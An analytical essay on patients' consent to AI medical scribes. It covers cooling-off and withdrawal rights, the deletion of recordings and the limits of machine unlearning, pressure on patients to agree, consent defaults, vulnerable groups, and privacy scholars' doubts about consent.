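The second condition is the best argument for the idea. Patients can't know before a session what they will say, just as online shoppers can't inspect a coat before it arrives. A patient who agreed to recording without thinking about it may feel differently after spending half the session talking about a sister's drinking.

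The delay on secondary use follows a suggestion from consumer credit. Borrowers can't easily cancel a loan they have already spent, so some people proposed that lenders hold back the money until the cooling-off period had ended. If a vendor could use the recording from the first day, a patient who asked for deletion on the sixth would be in a similar position. Even with the delay, deletion may not reach every copy.

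A clinic could undermine such a period by putting a waiver in a long intake form, where patients might miss it. Buyers of used cars in Victoria can similarly waive their cooling-off right, and in some parts of the trade 30% to 40% of sales involved a waiver. Buyers often learned that they were signing one only when they came to collect the car.

If some people don't cancel an encyclopedia order because they fear offending the salesperson, more will probably hesitate to delete a recording their therapist made, since they will see the therapist again. A delete button on the clinic's portal would help, especially if the clinician didn't learn who had pressed it. Sovern's results suggest that the clinician should also mention the right to delete the recording aloud at the end of the session.

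Most patients would still do nothing, so the result depends mainly on what happens to the recordings of people who stay silent. If patients objected to secondary use as often as the New York patients objected to sharing data with the scribe's supplier, about 590 in 1,000 would object. Suppose 2% of the 1,000 ask for deletion. Nearly three-quarters of Sovern's sellers reported cancellation rates no higher than that. Even if all 20 are objectors, the vendor can still use about 570 recordings against the patients' wishes. If the clinic instead deletes the audio unless patients agree to further use, and only 2% agree, the vendor gets 20 recordings.

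An opt-in rule has less downside for patients than for buyers. A buyer who forgets to confirm doesn't get the solar panels, but a patient who forgets loses nothing from the visit because the clinician still has the note. The vendor loses data and may charge the clinic more.

For clinics that delete recordings promptly, as NHS England allows, a compulsory period could backfire, because keeping the audio for seven days would prolong the risk of a leak. A patient who finds a mistake in the note may want the audio to prove it, which is some reason to keep it that long. But if the clinic already rules out secondary use, as UCSF Health does, a patient gains little else from a longer period.

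Promising patients that they can delete the recording later may also make them more likely to agree. Sovern cites research in which people bought things because they expected to cancel if necessary, then found they didn't have time to do so. A doctor who says "you can always delete it" might get more patients to agree without improving their understanding of storage or secondary use.

Reading the AI-drafted note could help patients understand what they are agreeing to at their next visit. A patient who has read one draft knows how the software condenses an hour of talk and what it gets wrong, which few patients know when they first agree. But the note doesn't show who holds the audio or for how long, so the clinic would have to state that on the same screen as the delete button.

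## What can withdrawing consent undo?

People can usually withdraw consent to AI recording at any time, whereas a cooling-off period ends after a few days. The later they withdraw, the less it undoes, because the software turns the recording into a transcript and a note, and the vendor may then use the data for other purposes.

| When the person withdraws | What can stop or go | What usually stays |
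|---|---|---|
| During the session | The rest of the recording | What the phone has already captured, until somebody deletes it |
| Before the professional signs the note | Audio, transcript and AI draft | The duty to write a note; with some vendors, a back-up copy |
| After the note enters the record | Audio and transcript, if they still exist | The note |
| After secondary use begins | Use of later sessions | De-identified copies, and any model trained on them |

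### While the recording is running

During the recording, the patient only has to ask for it to stop. The physician can stop it at any time and restart it later, according to The Ottawa Hospital's patient web page *Microsoft Dragon Copilot*.

Stopping a recording protects only what the patient has not yet said. The phone keeps no copy once it has uploaded the audio. Nuance's *DAX Copilot FAQs* confirm this for an earlier version of the same product. A patient therefore cannot tell what happens to the copy on the server by watching the doctor close the app. In the version for nurses, Microsoft distinguishes between pausing a recording, which the nurse can resume, and stopping it, which ends the session. In both cases, what was already recorded still exists, and the patient has to ask separately for its deletion.

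The Ottawa Hospital asks only the patient for consent, on the grounds that the information is the patient's. A relative whose remarks the phone picked up therefore has no consent to withdraw. Patients may also underestimate what there is to delete. The phone records the whole conversation and the software leaves the small talk out of the note, but the hospital tells patients that the tool "only records clinical information".

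### Before the professional signs the note

Withdrawing consent can undo the most after the session ends but before the clinician signs the note. The clinician can still discard the AI draft and write the note by hand, and the audio and transcript are usually not yet part of the record.

Whether the vendor's copies also disappear depends on the product. WriteUpp's clinic software deletes the audio and transcription after the clinician finalises the encounter, so late paperwork delays the deletion. The Athelas scribe deletes data after a number of days set by the clinic, and deletes nothing if the clinic leaves the field empty. If the clinic enters a very short period, a warning appears that this will remove nearly all the scribe's history. The setting deletes data by age across the whole site, so a clinic can't use it to carry out one patient's request. With Commure's scribe, an encrypted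 copy remains after the clinician's deletion.

Withdrawal at this stage removes a word-for-word recording, but the professional still remembers the conversation and has to document it. Removing the recording would satisfy someone like XY, who objected to audio evidence, but it doesn't help a patient who wishes they had never mentioned the subject.

### Once the note is in the record

Once the note is signed, record-keeping law protects it. American states generally require clinics to keep medical records for years, and HIPAA lets patients request a correction but gives them no right to erase an accurate entry. If the clinic refuses the correction, the patient can add a statement of disagreement. These rules make sense because the next doctor may rely on the note, and a patient who sues for malpractice will need it. Headway's *Scribe*, a help page for therapists, says the progress note stays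 in the client's record even when the company deletes the transcript.

Patients can still ask for any remaining audio to be deleted. The Ottawa Hospital keeps audio and other identifiable data for up to 90 days and deletes a recording if the patient emails its privacy office. Jose Saucedo, who is suing Sharp HealthCare, allegedly complained to his clinic about a recording. The clinic replied that the audio would stay on its vendor's servers for about 30 days and that nobody could remove it sooner, according to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*. Glacis is a vendor summarising one side's allegations, so this is weak evidence of what Sharp's system could do.

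A deletion request may also miss related data. Microsoft keeps the audio of a conversation for up to 90 days. It keeps clinicians' dictation for 180 days, to adapt the software to each user's voice. If a doctor dictates remarks about a patient after the visit, those remarks can outlast the recording of the visit.

Withdrawal can also come too late if a lawsuit already looks likely, because the clinic may then have to preserve whatever evidence it holds. If a client wants a recording deleted because of a custody case, the clinic may no longer be able to do so.

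### After secondary use has begun

De-identification removes the details that link a transcript to a patient. This protects the patient if the data leaks, but it makes withdrawal harder because the vendor has no easy way to find the transcript later. Pseudonymised data protects patients less, but it is easier to withdraw because staff could use the key that links transcripts to patients to find the right one.

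Headway lets therapists, but not clients, choose whether the company keeps de-identified transcripts to improve its products. If a therapist opts out, Headway stops keeping later transcripts, but the opt-out does not apply to those already de-identified. A client who withdraws consent after five months may therefore leave de-identified transcripts of those sessions in the company's data.

At The Ottawa Hospital, one consent covers both the note and the use of patients' information to train and develop the AI model. If a patient withdraws afterwards, the hospital promises to delete the recording but makes no such promise about de-identified data, which Microsoft may use for any lawful purpose. Identifiable data must be "destroyed or anonymized" by the end of a 90-day limit, so some of it may remain in anonymized form.

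Some patients never learn that there is consent to withdraw. Hospitals in Washington State don't have to tell patients that their anonymised data trains AI, according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. The lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital alleges that the hospital let Abridge take recordings off-site and use them to improve Abridge's products, according to Van Alstin's *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. A court has already allowed similar claims against Otter, a company that transcribes meetings, to go ahead, though the judge decided only that the allegations were plausible, according to the law firm Baird Holm.

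### Why a model can't simply forget one person

A clinic's database stores each patient's entry separately, so staff can find and delete it. A trained AI model instead consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts slightly after each batch of text. Each patient's transcript may have changed many of the same parameters by tiny amounts, so nobody can identify which ones belong to a particular patient.

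The reliable remedy is to remove the transcript from the training data and train a new model from scratch. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a review, calls this prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. A company could collect requests and retrain once for all of them (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024), but it would have to retrain again as more requests arrived. Finding the right transcripts would also be difficult, because training data is rarely organised by person and a patient may appear in a sister's transcript as well as their own.

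Retraining takes less work if developers plan for it. The 2026 review describes one approach, in which they split the data into separate portions so that deleting data requires retraining only on the portion that contained it. *FlexOlmo* (2025) presents a language model whose developers trained its parts independently on different owners' data. Whoever runs the model can leave out one owner's part, with a guarantee that it has no influence. A hospital could withdraw from a joint model this way, but withdrawing a single patient's data would require leaving out or retraining the hospital's whole part. Developers can't add this structure to an ordinary model after training it.

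Machine unlearning is the search for methods that make an existing model behave as if it had never seen certain data, using less computation than retraining it from scratch. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five of these methods in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a language model to memorise these details. Then they used each method to make the model forget some of the details.

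Researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that one unlearning method was meant to remove, even though the model usually produced nonsense when asked for them. A language model ranks every possible next piece of text by likelihood, and the method had pushed the correct answers to the bottom of the ranking. Anyone who knew this and could see the rankings, as the researchers could, was able to recover the postcodes by looking only at letters and digits and picking the least likely one at each step.

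The 97% figure is the best result for one type of information, and the experiment made recovery easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had trained the model on the details through repeated questions and had full access to its workings. A scribe vendor's model is much less likely to have memorised something one patient said once, and outsiders can usually reach it only through an app. But a vendor that checked a deletion by asking its model questions could still wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

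The right remedy depends on why the patient withdrew. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing it in the model's answers. A patient who objects to a company using their words without permission needs removal, because filtering the answers doesn't address that objection. A patient who fears exposure needs suppression. Removal may not be enough for them, because a model can infer someone's health from data about similar people combined with what a user types in. Regulators can also seek the deletion of an entire model, but that is a penalty for unlawful collection, and a company would not do it because one patient changed their mind.

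Withdrawal is much easier to carry out before training starts. A company can remove a transcript from a dataset like any other file, provided it can still tell whose transcript it is. Delaying secondary use, as in the review-and-delete period, would therefore achieve more than any current unlearning method, as long as the company also delayed de-identification.

### How would the patient know?

Patients have few ways to check that a deletion has happened. Law360 reports in *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* that Gail Renee Raphael tried to obtain the recording an AI scribe had made of a telehealth visit in March. A Washington judge ruled in 2026 that patients have no right to such recordings. According to the American Medical Association, which filed a brief in the case, the judge considered exam-room audio administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten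 notes.

The ruling comes from a county trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it, and it concerned access, not deletion. Its reasoning could even make deletion easier, because the laws that require clinics to keep medical records don't obviously apply to audio that is only an aid to writing the note. But a patient who can't demand a copy of the audio also can't find out whether it still exists or compare the note with what was said. UK patients can request the audio while the clinic holds it, so a request made after the deletion date gives them at least a rough check on whether it was deleted.

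Elsewhere, patients have to rely on what the clinic tells them, and the clinic has to rely on the vendor. Nurses who use Microsoft's scribe can't play recordings back, so they can't check either. Outside auditors of AI models can't access companies' private training data, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Patients can make their own recording with a consumer app, but HIPAA doesn't cover it there. The app's user agreement determines what happens to that copy, as Sara Gerke points out in Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

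Experience with other companies gives reason for doubt. For *Let My Data Go*, Van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026) sent deletion requests in late 2025 to the data brokers registered in California, companies that collect and sell information about people they have no dealings with. State law requires a broker to tell the person whether it has complied, but only 97 of 322 reported a result. The researchers used an invented person, so the brokers had nothing to delete, and some may have ignored the request for that reason. Even so, someone who gets no reply can't tell whether the company found nothing, deleted everything or never read the message. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process requests from a single state portal, and it is too early to know how well that works.

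Websites are a closer comparison to AI scribes, because people agree first and may later change their minds. Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, visited popular websites from within the EU, accepted tracking and then withdrew their consent. Advertising or analytics cookies, small files used to track visitors, remained on 69 of the 120 sites that let people withdraw the same way they had agreed. On 101 of 136 sites that used a standard consent system, at least one outside company received the consent but not the withdrawal. Forty-five of those sites passed the withdrawal on to none of the companies the researchers had detected.

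The study probably overstates the failures somewhat. The software that classified the cookies makes mistakes, and some sites may have notified companies through channels the researchers couldn't see. A clinic has far fewer recipients to notify than a website full of advertising, and it has a contract with its scribe vendor. But in a clinic too, a withdrawal still has to be passed from the person who hears it to the companies that hold the data, and it may not reach them if a receptionist only ticks a box in the chart.

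Withdrawing can also take more effort than agreeing. Kancherla and colleagues counted it as a breach of EU rules when a website required extra steps to withdraw. A patient at The Ottawa Hospital can agree by telling the doctor but must write to the privacy office to withdraw consent after the appointment. This isn't a breach, because Canadian law is different, but the extra step will deter some people from withdrawing.

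### Protection or reassurance

A right to withdraw consent that works badly could do harm if it makes people less careful. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested a related idea in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013). They invited students to fill in a profile for a campus website, telling some that the site would publish every profile and others that it would publish a random half. The second group faced a smaller risk but disclosed less, apparently because they felt less control over publication. In another experiment, people who could explicitly permit or refuse publication of their answers were more willing to answer sensitive questions.

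The researchers concluded that people focus on whether they control the release of information and neglect what others can do with it afterwards. Patients asked to consent to recording could make the same mistake. They can control the release by stopping the recording and later withdrawing consent, but the vendor's contract governs storage and AI training. Telling patients they can withdraw consent might therefore lead them to say more.

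If patients speak more openly in a consultation because they think they can withdraw consent later, that isn't necessarily bad. Half of the New York patients said they would hold back about illicit activity in front of a scribe, and a doctor can usually give better care to someone who doesn't. The extra openness is a benefit if deletion works as the patient expects, but otherwise the patient has taken a risk because of a false belief. Nobody seems to have tested whether promising patients that they can withdraw consent changes what they say to a scribe.

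Some medical research projects have tried to make changing or withdrawing consent a normal part of participation. They use dynamic consent, which lets people see what they have agreed to on an online platform and change it as the study goes on. The CHRIS health study in South Tyrol, Italy, has used this approach since 2011. The number of changes participants make is hard to interpret on its own, because few changes, like few cancellations, could mean either that people are content or that they haven't got around to acting.

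Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) object in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* that dynamic consent shifts the work of judging research from ethics committees to individuals. The objection is stronger for AI scribes, because a patient with twenty recorded visits a year is unlikely to manage the settings for each.

Still, a right that few people use can matter a great deal to those who need it, such as a patient who discovers that a relative works for the vendor. If patients had asked for deletion after only one visit in a thousand, they would have made about 2,600 requests for the visits Kaiser recorded by the end of 2024. People also use deletion rights in large numbers when they care enough. California's registered data brokers reported 58 million deletion requests for 2024, although one person can send hundreds, and paid services send many on their customers'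 behalf.

The right to withdraw consent can also help people who never use it. A vendor that must be able to delete any patient's recording on request has to know where every copy is, which helps after a leak. And a patient who can withdraw without losing care, as Colorado's law allows in therapy, has less reason to fear agreeing in the first place.

The right to withdraw consent protects patients against future recordings, and protects them fairly well when the audio is only a few weeks old. Once their data is in secondary use, it mostly just reassures them. "You can withdraw at any time" is accurate, but many patients will take it to mean that everything will be deleted. At The Ottawa Hospital, a fuller answer would be that the hospital will delete the recording on request, but the note will stay and de-identified data may stay too.

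## Can people say no, and what do extra steps cost?

Patients who want to keep a conversation off a company's server usually have to refuse at the start, because withdrawing consent later undoes little. Colorado forbids therapists from denying therapy to clients who refuse, and many clinics promise that refusing won't affect care. A patient can believe that promise and still find it hard to say no, because the person asking is the one they came to for help.

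### Pressure that nobody intends

Even when the doctor doesn't insist, some patients agree because they need something from the doctor, such as a prescription or a sick note, and others agree out of affection. One doctor in the New York study told Lawrence and colleagues that patients say "Anything to help you, Doc", and another asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" The RCGP, the professional body for British family doctors, notes in its guidance on filming consultations that some patients may feel a duty to agree even if only others will benefit.

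Trust also makes refusing harder. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* describes UK focus groups whose participants generally trusted clinicians more than researchers or company representatives, though many doubted that clinicians knew enough to explain the risks of AI.

People who aren't under this kind of pressure tend to underestimate it. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked one group whether they would let an experimenter read the search history on their unlocked phone, and 27% said yes. When experimenters made the request to another group, 92% complied. The gap also appeared with bag searches, and it persisted when people had a financial incentive to predict accurately. Meeting the experimenter may have reassured some of the 92%. But a patient has more reason to comply than these volunteers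 did, because the patient needs the doctor's help.

Surveys about AI scribes also ask people to predict their own behaviour. At the British fracture clinic, 29 of 54 patients told Kathiramalai and colleagues that a clinician's recommendation would make no difference to whether they consented, 19 said it would make them more likely to, and six said less likely. A clinician recommending it in person would probably persuade more than 19. Legislators who assume that clients can simply decline may also be underestimating the pressure to agree.

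### Anything from 6% to 97%

Doctors filmed consultations for teaching and research long before AI scribes existed, and the share of patients who agreed depended heavily on how they were asked. *The reactions of patients to a video camera in the consulting room* (Martin and Martin, 1984) reports on 637 consultations with five doctors at a practice in Bedford, England. Some patients got a consent form from the receptionist, ticked a box and handed it to the doctor. Others learned about the camera only when they entered the consulting room, where the doctor explained its purpose and asked whether they minded. Of the patients who got the form, 20% refused, compared with 3% of those the doctor asked.

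Two of the doctors used both methods, so differences between doctors can't explain the whole gap. Their patients refused 15% of the time with the form and 3% when the doctor asked. The comparison still isn't a fair experiment, because both doctors used forms first and asked in person later. During the project, a local newspaper also ran a front-page story about the confidentiality of the recordings.

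Patients who agreed in person were less worried afterwards than those who had signed a form. Among them, 13% thought the camera made the consultation less confidential, against 27% of those who had signed, and 7% against 22% felt less willing to talk about embarrassing matters. If many reluctant patients had agreed because they found it harder to refuse a doctor than to tick a box, the figures would probably have gone the other way. The doctors may have reassured people, or the form, which mentioned teaching and research, may have alarmed them. Differences between the doctors' patients probably account for some of the gap.

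Patients were also more candid away from the practice. Among those who had agreed, 9% of those who filled in the questionnaire there felt less willing to discuss embarrassing matters, compared with 22% of those who answered by post weeks later. Only about half of the postal questionnaires came back, perhaps mostly from people with complaints. Even so, clinics that survey patients about AI scribes at the end of a visit probably get less candid answers than they would later.

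Doctors at a training practice in semi-rural Scotland tried to remove all pressure to agree in the mid-1980s. They left letters in the waiting area, and 61 of 273 patients who returned to reception agreed to filming at a later date. They then gave 830 patients a letter inviting them to take part, and 48 volunteered. The doctors concluded that these low rates cast doubt on the more coercive methods of earlier studies. Critics replied that the doctors had measured volunteering, which takes effort, and that nobody had checked whether patients understood the letter. In research by two of the critics, about 80% of more than 800 patients had agreed after receiving written information and a consent form, with a researcher available to answer questions.

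In two other British studies, nearly four in five patients also agreed to be filmed. In *The ‘One in a Million’ study*, which built an archive of filmed consultations, 334 of 421 eligible patients agreed. In *Consent rates for video-recording general practice consultations*, Neal, Ali and colleagues approached 260 patients with the help of interpreters, and 77.3% agreed.

| How the request came | Share who agreed to filming |
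|---|---|
| Doctor asks in the consulting room, Bedford | 97% |
| Receptionist hands over a form, Bedford | 80% |
| Request for a research archive, west of England | 79% |
| Researcher asks, with interpreters available | 77% |
| Letter in the waiting area, filming at a later date, Scotland | 22% |
| Letter inviting volunteers, Scotland | 6% |

These patients can't have differed enough to explain such a range. If the Scottish and Bedford patients were roughly alike, about nine in ten neither wanted filming enough to volunteer nor objected enough to refuse their doctor. Many of the Scots may not have read the letter. Still, how patients were asked seems to have decided whether most of them agreed.

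Patients should refuse an AI scribe less often than the Bedford patients refused video recording, whichever consent method is used, because video is more intrusive than audio and the Bedford patients knew that other people would watch the tapes. The consent method should still affect refusals in much the same direction.

### When silence counts as an answer

A default is what happens to people who say nothing. In *Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing*, Montoy, Dow and Kaplan (2018) randomly varied one sentence heard by 8,715 patients in an urban emergency department. Patients in the opt-in group were told they could let the staff know if they wanted an HIV test, and 43.8% accepted one. Compared with that wording, asking "Would you like a test today?" raised acceptance by 11.5 percentage points, and saying "You will be tested unless you decline" raised it by 23.9 points. Offering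 patients $10 to take the test added only 15 points.

None of the three sentences contained information about HIV or the test, so the extra agreement can't have come from better understanding. An HIV test benefits the person who takes it, which gives a hospital some reason to treat silence as a yes. That reason is weaker for a recording that mainly helps the doctor, and weaker still for the vendor's use of the recording.

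Official guidance on AI scribes differs on how to inform patients and ask for their consent. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analyses 74 official documents, 13 of which deal directly with AI scribes. The Australian safety commission accepts waiting-room posters and notes on registration forms as ways of telling patients, while the privacy commissioner in Saskatchewan, Canada, asks for express written consent. If a clinic relies on a poster, a patient who objects has to raise the subject.

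Defaults can matter even more for secondary use. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which researchers sought permission to reuse health records. Only one, from Australia, compared both procedures. When parents were asked to let researchers link their children's vaccination and hospital records, 21% agreed if they had to opt in, against 95.6% if they had to opt out. Across all the opt-in studies, however, 84% of people agreed. Requiring an active yes would therefore not necessarily leave a vendor with almost no recordings to use. The result would probably depend on whether somebody asked patients directly or left them to find a form.

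### Companions, children, crisis and custody

A companion can make refusing harder. A patient who declines a recording in front of a violent partner suggests that there is something to hide. Lawrence and colleagues cite legal scholars who think AI scribes may be unsuitable for some conversations, including those about partner violence. Companions also have a stake, because a scribe can put their information in the patient's note. A Toronto doctor interviewed by Huang and colleagues said that when a man mentioned his wife's leg pain, the scribe put it in his note.

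A parent normally answers for a young child, but involving a parent may cause problems for a teenager. Patients as young as 13 could consent for themselves in the HIV testing trial, so a teenager may be able to agree to a test alone while a parent decides whether the clinic records the conversation about it. There is little evidence on what teenagers want. The British fracture clinic surveyed only adults, and the archive of filmed consultations excluded anyone under 18.

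People in crisis may mind being asked about recording more than being recorded. *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care* describes a trial of follow-up care after self-harm or suicidal thoughts, in which patients' sessions were recorded. Every patient interviewed was indifferent to the recording, and several forgot about it once the session began, but practitioners were nervous about it. The patients had agreed to join a trial and then to be interviewed, so they were probably more relaxed about recording than most people in their position.

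The British focus groups opposed seeking consent during distressing consultations, and one participant worried about "emotional pressure" even when nobody meant to exploit anyone. According to one Toronto doctor, patients who ask to turn the scribe off partway through a visit are usually already under stress and "just don't want to think about this new extra thing". These patients were able to say no, but only after the recording had begun.

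There is almost no evidence on people in custody, partly because researchers exclude them, as Montoy and colleagues did with patients in police custody. Prisoners usually can't choose another doctor, and they may reasonably wonder how staff will see a refusal. Even volunteers in an experiment rarely refuse to let a stranger read their search history, so a prisoner's recorded yes is weak evidence of a free choice. Parents in child-protection cases face a milder version of this problem, since a social worker could take a refusal as a sign that they are hiding something.

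### What an explanation takes out of a visit

Moving the request away from the doctor, or adding a form, could relieve some of the pressure to agree. But every extra step takes time and may put off people who would otherwise have agreed, as the tiresome step does in the invented clinic.

Fifteen of the 17 Toronto doctors described introducing the scribe and obtaining consent as a demand on the consultation. The estimate of two to five minutes for a new patient came from only one of them, who worked at a rural walk-in clinic with visits of 10 to 15 minutes, so the explanation would take between an eighth and a half of the visit. Another recalled patients who agreed and then kept asking questions, which was inconvenient for the doctor but showed that the patients were trying to understand.

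Whether those minutes are worthwhile depends on how often the patient returns. In the Pennsylvania pilot, note-writing time fell by about two minutes per appointment. If that saving is typical, an explanation of two to five minutes takes as long as the scribe saves over about one to two and a half visits. A family doctor who explains the tool once to a long-standing patient soon saves time overall, but a walk-in clinic that sees many people only once may not. The minutes aren't equivalent either, because the explanation takes time from the patient's appointment, while much of the saving is in the doctor's paperwork.

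Asking for consent can also make people uneasy. One of the New York physicians said that some patients respond, "Why do you have to ask me about this?" and thought that asking itself caused suspicion. Some of these patients may be right to be suspicious, since they do have something to decide.

Refusals also take staff time. Ontario's privacy commissioner says that patients who refuse must receive the "same or similar level of care", and the consent script in the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island tells them "you can say no". Saskatchewan's checklist goes further by including whether staff are available to take notes by hand. Atiku found that few documents specify who writes those notes or whether the appointment schedule changes, and argues that patients have a meaningful choice only if the organisation provides for this work.

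Atiku was the only person who coded the documents, and official guidance doesn't show what clinics do. The argument is still convincing, because if a clinic has filled the time a scribe saves with more appointments, each refusal makes the doctor run late, which gives the doctor a reason to discourage refusals.

### When the doctor doesn't bring it up

One Toronto doctor said that in very sensitive appointments, if they had not used a scribe with the patient before, "I usually just don't bring it up". This could mean that the doctor doesn't use the scribe, or that they use it without telling the patient.

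The doctor may have left the scribe off and taken notes in the usual way. The patient then wasn't recorded and had nothing to consent to, and the only loss was whatever benefit the scribe would have brought. Or the doctor may have recorded without asking, which would avoid the friction by taking away the patient's choice.

Huang and colleagues understood it in the first sense. They describe doctors choosing not to introduce the scribe when they expected its *presence* to be stressful, and they worry that patients seen without one may have less complete records. That reading is more natural, but the quoted words don't settle it. Only two of the 17 doctors used a scribe in every visit, so most were used to working without one. To check which was happening, a clinic could compare the vendor's list of recordings with the charts, though a standard sentence in a chart doesn't prove that anyone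 asked.

Doctors also distort the consent rate when they don't ask patients for consent. *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction*, a study of emergency patients under two successive HIV testing systems, shows how large this effect can be.

| | Opt-in phase | Opt-out phase |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients who got an offer | 27.9% | 75.8% |
| Patients with an offer who accepted | 62.7% | 30.9% |
| Eligible patients who had a test | 17.4% | 17.5% |

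The same share of patients had a test in both phases. The acceptance rate in the second row was twice as high under opt-in, but staff made far fewer offers in that phase, perhaps to the people most likely to say yes. Other things may also have changed between the phases. A longer consent procedure for AI scribes would give doctors more reason to choose whom they ask.

### Forms and screens that some people can't use

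A written or on-screen request takes the question out of the consulting room, but some patients can't use either format. The two trainee doctors who ran the palliative care pilot *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, in Halifax, Canada, visited patients at home and chose spoken consent because written consent was difficult for people with limited physical function. The Illinois therapy law requires written consent but accepts electronic agreement, which may help a person who can't hold a pen but not one who can't read the notice.

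Language support can remove some of these barriers. In the study by Neal and colleagues, researchers and professional interpreters helped patients through the request, and white and South Asian patients agreed at similar rates, even after allowing for how well they said they understood English. A clinic is unlikely to do such intensive fieldwork for a note-taking tool.

The people who struggle with forms are also missing from much of the evidence. The archive of filmed consultations excluded people who weren't fluent in English or lacked the capacity to consent, along with children and those who came on someone else's behalf. These groups made up 64 of the 485 patients the researchers approached. Leiserowitz and colleagues emailed their survey on AI scribes only to English-speaking patients in California, so it also missed people who don't use email. Surveys in which patients seem comfortable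 with digital consent have mostly reached people who can manage it.

Simplifying consent won't help patients whom the tool doesn't serve. A patient with a heavy accent asked one New York doctor whether the scribe would understand him. The doctor didn't know and left the scribe off. Another doctor said three-quarters of their patients spoke Spanish, which the product didn't support.

Active consent may also make the remaining recordings less representative. De Man and colleagues found that people who opted in to the reuse of their records were more likely to be men, to have more education and to have higher incomes. A vendor that trained its models only on people who opted in might have fewer voices from the groups whose speech those models already handle worst. Helping patients in those groups decide would be a fairer remedy than an opt-out rule, which would include many people who never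 learned they had a choice.

### The same question at every visit

A common objection to asking at every appointment is consent fatigue, where people get so many requests that they stop considering them. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI scribes. The nearest evidence comes from the British fracture clinic, where most patients wanted to be asked each time. But they were answering a questionnaire, and few of them can have been asked repeatedly. Asked what would make them more comfortable with the tool, only 10 chose a clear consent process, while 23 chose assurances about data protection and 17 a chance to review the notes.

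Asking for consent again is useful because people's answers depend on why they have come. In Bedford, 13% of all patients refused filming, but 33% of those with anxiety or depression refused, as did 37% of those with pelvic or perineal problems and six out of ten of those with breast problems. Of the 28 refusers who returned a questionnaire, 61% said they would agree to filming if they came with a different problem. Someone who consents during a visit about a sprained ankle has not necessarily agreed to a recording about depression a year later.

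Repeating the full explanation of the AI scribe at every visit would take minutes and soon lose the patient's attention, while asking only for permission to record takes seconds. The Toronto doctors said they explained the scribe mainly to first-time patients.

Frequent asking is harder on people who want to refuse than on people who are happy to agree. A patient who dislikes the AI scribe has to disappoint the doctor at every visit, and giving in once is enough for a recording to be made.

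### What a patient loses without the scribe

Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors thought scribes helped patients understand their care, because the doctors had to say aloud what they were finding and some summarised the plan at the end. Two noticed more of a patient's body language when they weren't typing. One had the scribe turn spoken advice, such as exercising and staying off social media, into a summary for patients with depression or anxiety.

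All 17 also reported transcription errors, and five found it harder to remember patients whose notes they hadn't written. In the palliative care pilot, one doctor saved time with the scribe and the other didn't. Each gave up on the first successful draft because it needed more than an hour of editing. A patient who declines the scribe therefore probably loses little at any one visit.

Clinics also lose little time when patients refuse. In one of the randomised trials, practitioners with a scribe spent about 20 minutes less a day on documentation. If that saving is spread evenly over the day's patients, a doctor would lose about four minutes of it when 20% refuse and nine minutes when 45% refuse, which is roughly the share of New York patients who did not agree after the fuller description. Explaining the tool to five new patients, at two to five minutes each, would take 10 to 25 minutes.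 On these figures, clinics could save more time by explaining the scribe faster than by persuading more patients to accept it.

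## What would a better process contain, and how could it be tested?

Changing the form or timing of a consent request helps only if consent can protect people's data, and many privacy scholars doubt that it can. The law professor Daniel Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argued that too many organisations collect personal data for anyone to deal with each one. Much of the harm also comes later, when organisations combine small pieces of information collected over time. People can't sensibly weigh the risks of handing over their data if they can't know how others will use it.

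In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) add that companies often discover valuable uses of data only after collecting it, so no notice could have mentioned them. They also describe a "transparency paradox", in which a notice simple enough to read leaves out important details, while a complete one would confuse even experts.

Refusing may not protect people either. The American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for similar patterns among other customers to work out who was probably pregnant. Similarly, a scribe vendor could train a model on the sessions of clients who agreed, and a clinic could then use it to draw conclusions about clients who refused from their typed notes.

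Asking more clearly or more often may not solve this. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, cites an experiment in which Omri Ben-Shahar and colleagues simplified a privacy notice to varying degrees, with essentially no effect on what people understood. The simpler sterilisation form did improve understanding, perhaps because people pay more attention to an operation than to a privacy notice. People also start with mistaken beliefs. In a 2014 Pew survey, 52% wrongly thought that a privacy policy means a company keeps everything it collects confidential, and a consent form could falsely reassure a therapy client in the same way. Asking more often also causes consent fatigue. Solove thinks express consent can even make matters worse, because a company that has it on record may feel entitled to do more with the data.

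Richards and Hartzog (2019), in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, are a little more hopeful. They think digital consent is most valid when people rarely have to choose, can easily imagine the possible harm and have reason to take the choice seriously. Consent to secondary use meets these conditions poorly, because the harm is vague and clients have little reason to dwell on it. Consent to recording today's session meets them better. Although the request may come every week, clients usually know what they want to talk about and can picture a relative or an employer hearing it.

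### What consent can still do

Solove's criticism concerns everyday dealings with apps, shops and websites. A therapy client deals with one clinic and perhaps one scribe vendor, so the number of requests matters less, but it is just as hard to foresee how the vendor will later use the data. *The Consent Myth*, an article on patients and privacy law, also concludes that relying on consent does too little for individual patients, though consent is useful in some contexts.

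*Money matters*, an article about consent to medical costs, separates three functions of consent in health care: giving permission, informing patients about risks, and playing a part in the relationship between patient and professional. The privacy scholars' criticism applies mostly to informing people about risks. A client's refusal to be recorded works even if the client doesn't understand pseudonymised data. Kathiramalai and colleagues found that some patients at the British fracture clinic opposed the use of AI whatever the circumstances. A real chance to refuse would help these patients much more than better information.

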